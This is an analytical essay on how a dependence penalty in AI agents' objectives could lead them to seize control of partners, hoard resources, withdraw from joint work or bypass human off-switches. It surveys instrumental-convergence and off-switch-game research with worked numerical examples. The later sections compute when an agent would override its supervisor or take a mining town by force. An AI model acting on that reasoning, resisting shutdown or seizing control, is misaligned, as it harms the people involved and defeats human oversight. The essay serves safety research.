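# When reducing dependence on others pushes AI agents toward self-sufficiency and control

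## What dependence is and the ways an agent can reduce it

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Few agents work entirely alone. A warehouse robot may need another robot to help it lift a load, and a program that writes software may need a person to explain what the customer wanted. An agent that relies on others can fail when they fail, so a designer who wants a robust agent might reward it for depending on them less. The agent might respond by arranging a backup. It is an open question whether such a reward could also push it to hoard resources, take control of its partners, evade the people who supervise it or give up joint work altogether.

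An older argument, called instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would all find resources and survival useful, even if they were not rewarded for independence. An agent might therefore take control of a partner because its objective penalizes relying on that partner, or because controlling a partner is useful for almost any goal. Evidence that agents seek power in general does not settle whether penalizing dependence makes them do it.

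People and companies face a similar choice. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Claude's began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. At around 14:43, a routing error locked some users out of ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Walker (2026) pointed out that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that single outages are common but three at once are unusual.

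Suppose a software firm's programmers work through Claude all day, and Claude fails one morning. The firm could then pay for another provider as well. It could help Anthropic, which makes Claude, become more reliable, for example by reporting faults. With enough money, it could buy Anthropic and run it. It could install a model on its own computers, or its programmers could go back to writing code by hand. The extra subscription is the obvious remedy, but it might have done little good on 3 September, the day of the three failures. Rivals can also share suppliers. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic rents a data centre for $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX, which also owns Grok. SpaceX's AI arm confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre on 3 September and apologised to "impacted compute partners", but nobody has shown that the three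 failures had a common cause.

### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to maximize its total reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action, or giving each action a probability, based on what it has observed. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase. This is usually the expected sum of rewards, but a designer can add other terms, such as a dependence penalty, which lowers the agent's score more the more it depends on others.

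Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in the same environment. In one common test problem, robots on a grid collect items. Every robot and every item has a level, and the robots standing next to an item can pick it up only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A level-1 robot beside a level-2 item can't collect it until another robot arrives. If every robot earns a reward whenever any of them collects something, their interests coincide. If only the collectors earn a reward, each robot has a reason to grab low-level items before the others do, though it still needs their help with high-level ones.

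### A measure of dependence

Dependence is how much worse an agent does when the others it relies on fail to do their part. Call it D:

D = (payoff if all partners do their part) − (payoff if all of them fail)

Both payoffs are net of what the agent has spent, and the agent's own arrangements are the same in both cases. If the level-1 robot earns 3 from the heavy item with help and 0 without help, its D is 3.

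How often partners fail does not affect D. A hospital with a single power line and no generator has the same D whether the line goes down every week or once in thirty years, because each failure leaves the operating theatre dark. The expected loss, which is the probability of failure multiplied by D, is much higher for the line that fails every week.

D also doesn't measure need. An agent that could do a job alone for almost the same return can still have a large D if it has stopped using its own tools and handed the work over. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) and similar work on trust between agents distinguish two cases that everyday speech conflates. In that paper's terms, an agent depends strongly on a partner it needs and weakly on a partner it is merely better off relying on.

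Measuring D requires running the same task twice, and *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) describes tests for language-model agents that come close to this. The tests start from a task in which every colleague answers properly. They then change the replies of one colleague whose information the main agent needs, while keeping the correct answer the same. That colleague may stay silent, give a true but incomplete answer, or answer about the wrong thing. In one example, it reports a failed clearance for April when the main agent needs the one for March, and the main agent concludes that no candidate is eligible when the right choice is a candidate called Marcus. The gap between the two runs is the agent's dependence on that colleague. The gap varies with the kind of failure, since silence is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer. Part of it also reflects the main agent's skill in spotting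 trouble, because the agent can ask again.

Earlier definitions treat dependence as a relation that either holds or does not. According to *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), an agent depends on another for a task if the task takes actions, plans or resources that the other has and the agent either lacks or could use only less conveniently. In *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, Grossi and Turrini give a game-theoretic version, in which player i depends on player j for an outcome when j's move in that outcome is the best one for i, whether or not it is best for j. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. When both stay silent, they depend on each other in this sense. Each does the other a favour, which Grossi and Turrini note is "obviously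 not under i's control", where i is the player who receives it.

If an agent can dictate what its partner does, the partner is no longer doing it a favour and becomes more like a tool. D, as defined above, counts only others who make their own choices, so it excludes a partner the agent controls. This way of counting is a convention, and much of what follows depends on it.

The quantities most similar to D come from work on fault tolerance. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a t-immune plan, in which nobody who follows the plan is worse off if up to t others depart from it. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) adds a limit, r, on how much a player who follows the plan can lose. D resembles r when everyone else departs from the plan, except that r covers any departure, including a malicious one, while D covers only partners who fail to do their part.

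### Five routes

The firm's options after the outage correspond to five things an agent can do about a partner that may fail.

An agent can also find a second partner. The 2022 paper on dependence networks calls this OR-dependence, because any one of several partners is enough, in contrast to AND-dependence, where the agent needs them all. Adding a partner doesn't change D, which compares success with the failure of every partner. It does make all the partners fail together less often, provided their failures are independent, but those of AI partners often are not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make the same mistakes, especially models that are accurate or come from the same developer. If so, a good independent partner becomes harder to find as models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and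 Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Choosing partners carefully helps to some extent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models and found that groups picked for the diversity of their outputs agreed on the same wrong answer less often than groups matched for ability.

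Somebody also has to decide which partner to believe. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three small or older models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each, and took a majority vote. On chemicals with two or more statements, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70, while the vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected the system against its worst member, but Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of nine chemicals is too small to separate the vote from the best model. The voting step can also fail, and adding more agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below that of the voting step.

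The agent can also help its partner become more reliable, which again leaves D unchanged and lowers the chance of a loss. The benefit may be larger than it seems when work passes down a chain. In a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, Barrak found that a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reports this result, concludes that making individual agents more reliable also reduces the errors that spread from them.

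The third route is control, which means being able to determine what another agent does, so that its free choice no longer affects the result. The idea that dependence leads to a wish for control is older than present-day AI. *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992) argues that if agent A depends on agent B, we can predict that A will want to influence B and that B has power to influence A. The sociologist Richard Emerson had earlier gone further and defined B's power over A as A's dependence on B. These are theories of social relations, and experiments are needed to test whether trained agents behave this way.

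An agent can also reduce its dependence by building its own capacity. It becomes self-sufficient when it can reach its goal without anyone else's contribution. A self-sufficient agent can still be supervised. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room without help, but its owner can switch it off.

The last way to reduce dependence is to withdraw, which means giving up the joint task and its gains so as not to rely on others. An example from Halpern shows why an agent might do this. A group sits down to bargain. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Someone who stays has a D of 2, while someone who leaves has a D of 0 and a sure payoff of 1. If there are ten others and each has a 7% chance of leaving, staying yields about 0.97 on average, so leaving is better even without a penalty on D. If the others are certain to stay,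 but the agent's objective subtracts D multiplied by a weight above 0.5, the agent still leaves and gets 1 instead of 2.

### A worked example

The following illustration puts the five routes side by side. The numbers are invented.

Suppose an agent has one partner, which fails 20% of the time. The agent gets 10 if the partner delivers and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and D is 8. For 0.5, the agent can add a second partner that is equally unreliable but fails independently. Either partner is enough, and the agent can tell when one has failed. For 1, it can either help its original partner or take control of it, and in both cases the partner then fails only 2% of the time. For 2, it can do the whole job itself with no risk of failure. It can also retreat to a solo task worth 5.

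| Arrangement | Payoff if the work gets done | Payoff if it does not | Chance of failure | Expected payoff | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner, as now | 10 | 2 | 20% | 8.40 | 8 |
| Second partner | 9.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 9.18 | 8 |
| Help the partner | 9 | 1 | 2% | 8.84 | 8 |
| Control the partner | 9 | 1 | 2% | 8.84 | 0 |
| Own capacity | 8 | – | 0% | 8.00 | 0 |
| Withdrawal | 5 | – | 0% | 5.00 | 0 |

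Without a penalty, the second partner is the best choice. If the designer scores each arrangement as its expected payoff minus L times D, where L is the weight of the penalty, the second partner scores 9.18 − 8L and control scores 8.84 whatever L is. The two scores are equal at L = 0.34 / 8 = 0.0425, and control scores higher at any larger L. A penalty of that weight is very light, since it takes only 0.34 off the second partner's expected payoff of 9.18.

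An agent that can take control never chooses to rely on its own capacity or to withdraw, because control has a higher expected payoff than either and the same D of zero. If control is impossible or the designer has forbidden it, the agent keeps its two partners under a light penalty and does the job alone when L is above 0.1475. If it cannot do the job alone either, it withdraws to the solo task when L is above 0.5225, giving up 4.18 of expected payoff to remove a 4% risk.

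Helping and controlling the partner take the same resources and leave it equally reliable, so the agent has no task-related reason to prefer either. But for any positive L, controlling scores 8L higher, only because a controlled partner is by convention no longer counted as another agent. The partner still breaks down 2% of the time, and when it does, the agent drops from 9 to 1.

The agent's choice also depends heavily on the assumed costs. If control cost more than 1.84, the agent would never choose it, because its own capacity would leave it better off at the same D. It matters just as much whether the second partner fails independently of the first. Tunctürk and colleagues borrow a model from reliability engineering in which some fraction of failures strikes every partner at once and the rest occur independently. In the illustration, once about 31% of each partner's failures come from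 a shared cause, the second partner is worth no more than help or control, even at L = 0. Above about 66%, its benefit is smaller than its cost of 0.5. When partners' failures are correlated, then, adding a second partner, which is the harmless option, is the first to stop being worthwhile, and even the smallest penalty on D then makes the agent control its partner instead of helping it.

### Penalties on other quantities

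A designer could instead penalize the agent for expected loss, the chance of failure times D. This is 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 for the second partner and zero for control. Control then scores higher than the second partner only if the penalty's weight exceeds 0.34 / 0.32 = 1.0625. This weight is not directly comparable with 0.0425, because the two weights multiply different quantities. The expected payoff already includes the expected loss once, and a weight of 1 counts it a second time, so the agent turns to control only if its designer counts every loss more than twice.

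This penalty also gives the agent some credit for helping. Help cuts the expected loss from 1.6 to 0.16, although it did not reduce D. Control still scores higher than help at any positive weight, but the margin falls from 8 times the weight to 0.16 times the weight.

One reason to penalize D itself is that the chance of failure is often unknown. The best model in the chemicals test never failed in 90 runs, but the method that Tunctürk and colleagues used still put its failure rate anywhere between 0.05% and 3.6%. An opponent might also cause a failure that looks rare in past records. D has the advantage of needing no probability estimates, but it gives an agent no credit for choosing reliable partners.

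Two other measures change the ranking. Following the idea of immunity, the designer could penalize the agent for the most it can lose when any single partner fails. If either of two partners is enough, that loss is zero, and the second partner beats control at every weight. Or the designer could keep counting a partner after the agent has taken control of it, because it can still break down. Help and control then tie at 8.84 − 8L, so the agent in this example would gain nothing by taking control, though own capacity and withdrawal would still have a D of zero.

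Some existing objectives resemble dependence penalties but actually penalize the use of a partner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets out an objective for agents that share a busy human. It adds up penalties for delay, for the agent's own searches, for each question put to the human and for each answer. An agent that asks fifty trivial questions incurs a large penalty although it depends very little on the human, while an agent that asks one question but can do nothing without the answer incurs almost no penalty and has a large D. Penalizing use would also treat help and control alike in the worked example, as long as the penalty applied when the agent called on a partner under its control.

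Other designs instead reward the agent for asking for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot that explores an area loses 1 point if it raises an alarm, gets no help and makes progress anyway. If a person helps and the robot then covers new ground, it earns between 6 and 11 points. The reward in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) depends on the share of obstacles that the agent uncovers by asking a human. It is zero if the agent uncovers none, expressly to rule out policies that never ask.

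An objective can also make an agent less vulnerable to its partners without penalizing dependence itself. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be robust when a partner departs from its expected behaviour. In their theory, such agents free-ride less on their partners' efforts, or not at all. In cooperative tests, one of them with language models, the trained agents worked reliably with unfamiliar partners. This is some evidence that protecting an agent from its partners need not turn it against them.

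## General arguments that capable agents seek resources and power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes an early version of the instrumental convergence argument. It claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) develops the argument through a robot that can rewrite its own software and whose only goal is to win at chess. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. Because a careless rewrite could change its goal and ruin those games, it also has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is. The argument so far does not involve other agents.

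Other agents can exploit a system whose preferences are inconsistent. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep paying to travel in a circle, and anyone who noticed could profit by selling it the trips. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It would end up maximizing expected utility, which is the sum of the values it assigns to possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

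Other agents can also be threats. An arsonist might give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, and a worried roboticist might unplug the chess robot, which would then win no more games. The robot therefore has a reason to resist having its goals changed or being unplugged. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal.

In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro's robot wants money for chess books and chess tutors, which makes other agents its suppliers. It might also obtain useful resources from them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each method and on whether its goal gives any weight to the people affected. Omohundro therefore recommends both cooperative goals and laws that are actually enforced.

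In the same essay, Omohundro argues that a system can protect its goal by making copies of itself or building other agents to pursue it. He expects it to go on protecting itself anyway, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. This gives the system a reason to avoid relying on others even without a dependence penalty.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He starts from the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very capable system might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom thinks we could still predict some of what it would do, because in a wide range of situations, an agent is more likely to achieve a wide range of goals if it survives, keeps the same final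 goals, reasons better, and has better technology and more resources.

The presence of other agents often weakens Bostrom's case. A partner may refuse to deal with an agent it cannot trust, so the agent may benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify that it has. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Thinking also uses resources, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its brain.

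The case for gathering resources without limit is strongest for an agent that has no serious rivals. Even if its goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could keep using resources to check the count, as long as checking did not require giving up anything it valued. Among agents of similar strength, latecomers may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom concedes that uncertainty about powerful rivals complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

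### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proves a formal version of this argument for Markov decision processes. A single agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and each state carries a reward. A partner or rival can appear only as part of the environment, responding to the agent according to fixed rules.

A small tree is enough to show the idea:

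```
start --- shut down ---> S  (stays there)
  |
  +------ carry on ----> corridor ---> A  (stays there)
                            |
                            +--------> B  (stays there)
```

Suppose only the long-run average reward counts, and the three end states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The shutdown state, S, is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does best to shut down in those two and to carry on in the other four.

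"Most reward functions" refers to a count over relabellings of the states. If we relabel the states in every possible way for any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of the relabelled versions favour the branch with more options as favour the other. The proof requires a symmetry in which, after we swap some pairs of states, the agent can do everything in the larger branch that it could do in the smaller one. Swapping S with A meets this requirement because the agent can stay in A just as it could stay in S. If the agent had to keep moving back and forth between A and B, no swap would work and the theorem would not apply.

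Turner and colleagues measure an agent's position by its POWER, which later researchers have computed in small grid worlds:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [best achievable value from s − reward in s]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. If all six orders are equally likely and the corridor earns nothing, POWER is 2 in S and 8/3 in the corridor, where the agent can still pick the better of two rooms.

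The theorem concerns the best possible policy for each reward function. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and training may not find the best policy. If a developer makes S worth 3, the optimal policy is to shut down, however many relabelled versions favour carrying on. The theorem also doesn't cover taking resources from others. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that an agent which values later rewards almost as much as early ones would usually do best to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad (2026) quotes and disputes this conjecture in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

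The same counting can favour keeping a partner. Suppose the agent can reach A and B alone, but can reach C only with the help of a partner that never fails. If it keeps the partner, it can always get 3. If it breaks off, it gets 8/3 on average. Breaking off is worse in two of the six reward orders and never better. In those two, the agent that keeps its partner has a D of 1, because its reward would fall from 3 to 2 if the partner failed. An agent that keeps its options open may therefore become more dependent, and it would leave only if the dependence penalty had a weight above 1.

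### When an agent would trade and when it would take

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled a universe of separate regions, where some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the sum.

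An agent that is indifferent to a region where people live may still find what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch" there, a plan that returns all the resources it uses and yields extra. Solar panels, for example, eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the plan is compatible with an optimal strategy for the other regions, at least one optimal strategy includes gathering resources where the people live. If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy includes gathering resources there.

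Making the agent care somewhat about the people's region gives them only limited protection. Let Δu be the most that the state of the region can change the agent's utility. If using the region's resources elsewhere would add more than Δu to the agent's utility, the agent still gathers them.

The Bit Universe is a toy example in which each region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit, and its utility rises with the number of 1s in the regions it values. As long as the other regions start with at least m zeros, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to. If it does value that region, it burns bits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 remains, regardless of what the inhabitants would have preferred.

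Earlier writers, including Waser and Hall, had argued that powerful systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade, but only while trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means. They think trade would bring in more only if the agent were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their model assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions, whoever lives in the region, and does not represent how those people decide to respond.

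A hypothetical example shows how an agent's own abilities can change whether it prefers trade or seizure. Suppose an agent can trade with a mining town for ten years and earn 3 units a year, or 30 in all. It could instead seize the town's stockpile, worth 20, but the miners would leave and the mine would stand idle, so trade is better. If the agent learns to run the mine itself at the same 3 a year, seizing the town brings in 50, from the stockpile plus ten years of mining, and the agent's need for the miners no longer protects them.

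An attempt to seize the town might also fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, pointed out that an AI with a lower chance of winning has less motive to fight, because it weighs the expected utility of conflict against that of cooperation. If failure leaves the agent in the example with nothing, seizing the town is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%.

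Proposals to give AI systems property rights rely on similar calculations. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi describes a scheme by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in which AIs would still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. That incentive lasts only while AIs need the labour. His own *The case for AI property rights* relies instead on AIs restraining one another. If there are many AIs and none can seize control alone, even one that only wants paperclips does better to work, invest and buy them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, replies that AIs could respect one another's property and still exclude humans, who would have little to offer them and could not resist much.

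### From useful to pursued

Thorstad objects that these arguments move too quickly from the claim that power would help agents reach their goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank even with no risk of getting caught. The claim that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity requires a further step. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, Thorstad is arguing that Δu may be very large.

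Omohundro said that these drives appear unless designers counteract them, so much of the disagreement is about how hard they are to counteract. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models understand moral reasons. GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give every living human tumours to find a cancer cure faster. But a chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do if it were acting on its own and had something to gain.

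In one objection to Turner and colleagues, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go, the danger has an easy fix. If they would instead value all the sheep-counting states about equally and stay away, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. I find no answer to this in the counting argument itself. The resource model avoids the objection because its agent gathers resources for what it can do with them elsewhere.

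Relabelling also leaves out where an agent's values come from. Thorstad remarks that someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided a robber's swapped values. Training is imperfect, but it does not shuffle rewards at random.

According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that a bias is weaker than a guarantee. Gallow finds that very capable agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering people could close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep an option open is also different from a tendency to make it as secure as possible. An agent might choose a plan that leaves its partner free to help tomorrow without doing anything to ensure that the partner does. Gallow's distinction matters for dependence because taking control of a partner is a way to make its help more secure.

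Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney (2025) replies in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with a definition that does not mention the agent's own goals. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney then considers agents whose utilities are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the position that offers more. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

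However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. The proof compares two positions, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

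Relying on a partner often makes the best outcome more likely but exposes the agent to a bad outcome it could have avoided by working alone. An agent that would settle for less than the best outcome would then work alone, while one that would accept only the best would take the partner. We therefore cannot predict which an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal. The thesis may predict very little in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney does not argue that real AI agents' goals resemble random draws, and Thorstad's case depends on those goals being quite different from random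 draws. But Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

### What a dependence penalty adds

None of these arguments includes a dependence penalty, but we can work out what one would add. Suppose a partner fails with probability p, and the agent loses D if it does. Without a penalty, the agent would give up as much as pD, its average loss, for a replacement that never fails, whether that is its own capacity or a partner under its control. With a penalty of weight L, it would give up as much as (p + L)D, as if the partner's chance of failure were higher by L. In the earlier worked example, where p is 0.2 and D is 8, an L of 0.1 raises the most the agent would give up from 1.6 to 2.4.

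If the partner never fails, the agent without a penalty would give up nothing to replace it, while the penalized agent would give up as much as 0.8. So the penalty creates an incentive to replace a perfectly reliable partner and strengthens the existing incentive to replace a less reliable one. The agent may also want control for Omohundro's reasons, such as using the partner's resources for something else, and the penalty doesn't change those reasons.

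It can also lead the agent to choose force over trade. Trading with the mining town has a D of 30, so an L of 0.5 cuts its score from 30 to 15. The agent would then try to seize the town if its chance of success were above 30%, rather than above 60%.

A dependence penalty does not reward power itself, though. Once D reaches zero, the agent gains nothing more from the penalty, and it can reach zero by withdrawing to a job so small that it needs nobody and holds fewer resources than before. But an agent that is unsure of its own D might, like the maker of 32 paperclips, keep adding and checking backups as long as its objective didn't penalize doing so.

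Gaining power can also increase dependence. Omohundro's robot gathers money partly to hire tutors, and Anthropic gained computing power by renting a data centre from SpaceX. Specialization has the same effect. If an agent earns 6 by doing everything itself, it might earn 10 by concentrating on what it does best and trading for the rest, but only 2 if its partner fails to deliver. Specializing raises its D from 0 to 8, but still earns it more on average if the partner fails less than half the time. A penalized agent specializes only if p + L is below 0.5. If L alone is above 0.5, it stays self-sufficient and earns 6 instead of 10, even with a partner that never fails.

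Power can rest entirely on other people's goodwill. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. By Tarsney's definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But a friend who wanted pineapple would get it only because the others gave way, so that friend's D would equal whatever the pineapple was worth. An agent in that position with no dependence penalty could leave things as they are, but a penalized agent would have a reason to make sure the others could not refuse.

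## Human oversight as a dependence an agent might want to reduce

A supervisor with a stop button can keep an agent from achieving its goal, just as a partner can. Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a load worth 10, and its supervisor mistakes a shadow for a person and presses the button. The robot earns nothing, as it would if a second robot had dropped its end of the load. The robot's D therefore includes the supervisor, even though the supervisor doesn't help carry the load.

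If there really had been a person in the aisle, the supervisor would have been right to interrupt the robot, and the interruption would have helped a robot that cared about that person. So whether oversight works against an agent's goals depends on how often the agent expects people to intervene by mistake and how often it expects to be mistaken itself.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which does not know exactly what that is. For example, a gardening robot might consider cutting down an old apple tree. Let U be the value to the owner of cutting it down, which is positive if the owner wants the tree gone and negative if the owner loves it. The owner knows U but could never write down everything they want from the garden.

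The robot moves first. It can cut the tree down at once, or switch itself off, or defer, which means that it announces its plan and lets the owner decide. If it defers, the owner either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Both of them receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Owner would allow it | Owner would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

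An owner who always chooses correctly will allow the robot's plan if it is good and switch the robot off if the plan would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such an owner is never worse than the robot's other moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. This is because the owner's choice gives the robot free information about U, which never hurts a rational decision-maker.

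The proof requires the owner's choice to depend on U. Lightning can also switch a robot off, but it does so whether the robot's plan is good or bad. If cutting down the tree is worth 2 on average, and lightning disables one waiting robot in ten, then waiting is worth 1.8 and acting at once is worth 2. A robot that thought its owner's decisions were just as unrelated to the quality of its plan would have no reason to defer.

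### How much human error an agent will tolerate

Suppose the robot thinks that cutting down the tree is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The robot should therefore defer if e is below 0.4. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should defer only if e is below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting should defer only to someone who errs less often than the robot would by acting. A confident agent therefore tolerates very little human error, even if its only aim is to help.

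Sometimes that is the right attitude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula:

incentive to defer = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

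Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action increases with U. The |μ| term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The σ² term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

A robot that has no idea what its owner wants is not much use, so designers should not simply make robots as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced that value, and the reduction was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the incentive may weaken if the robot can learn what its owner wants in some other way.

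A dependence penalty makes the robot tolerate less error from its owner. At 60% confidence, a robot that defers gets 6 on average if the owner always chooses correctly and −4 if the owner always chooses wrongly, so its D is 10. A robot that acts at once gets 2 on average regardless of what the owner would have chosen, so its D is 0. If the owner's error rate is e and the penalty has weight L, deferring scores 6 − 10e − 10L, and the robot defers only if e + L is below 0.4. At 95% confidence, D is still 10 but e + L must be below 0.05, so if L is above 0.05 the robot would bypass even an owner who never made a mistake.

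### Unequal stakes

These limits are so strict partly because the possible gain and loss are the same size. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the robot to have any beliefs about U and the human to make any pattern of errors. It shows that the robot needs only five numbers to choose between acting and deferring: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of the two cases. Deferring beats acting if the harm the robot expects the human to prevent is greater than the benefit it expects the human to block.

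Suppose the tree's roots may be holding up a wall. The robot still assigns a 95% chance to cutting it down being worth +10, but now assigns a 5% chance to −100. The owner is nervous and blocks 20% of good plans, but also 90% of bad ones. Acting has an expected value of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, while deferring has an expected value of 7.6 − 0.5 = 7.1. The robot therefore defers, because the owner would usually prevent the large loss. A dependence penalty would need a weight of about 0.18 to make the robot act instead, compared with less than 0.05 in the version with equal stakes.

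Wängberg and colleagues also show how a robot can be in conflict with a human while trying to serve that human's interests. They model a human who sometimes errs as one who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for them, and in those cases the robot and the human are opponents.

### Obedience and performance

The robot may be overconfident. Suppose a good plan gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. The robot is 95% sure of each plan, but only 60% of its plans are good, and the owner misjudges 10% of them. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 on average and deferring 8.5, so it acts. Acting actually yields 2 on average, whereas deferring would have yielded 5.

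*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how such mistakes arise. In the paper's setup, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot can learn from them what the human wants. If the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate of the human's preferences will serve the human at least as well on average as blind obedience, and better whenever the human is not perfectly rational.

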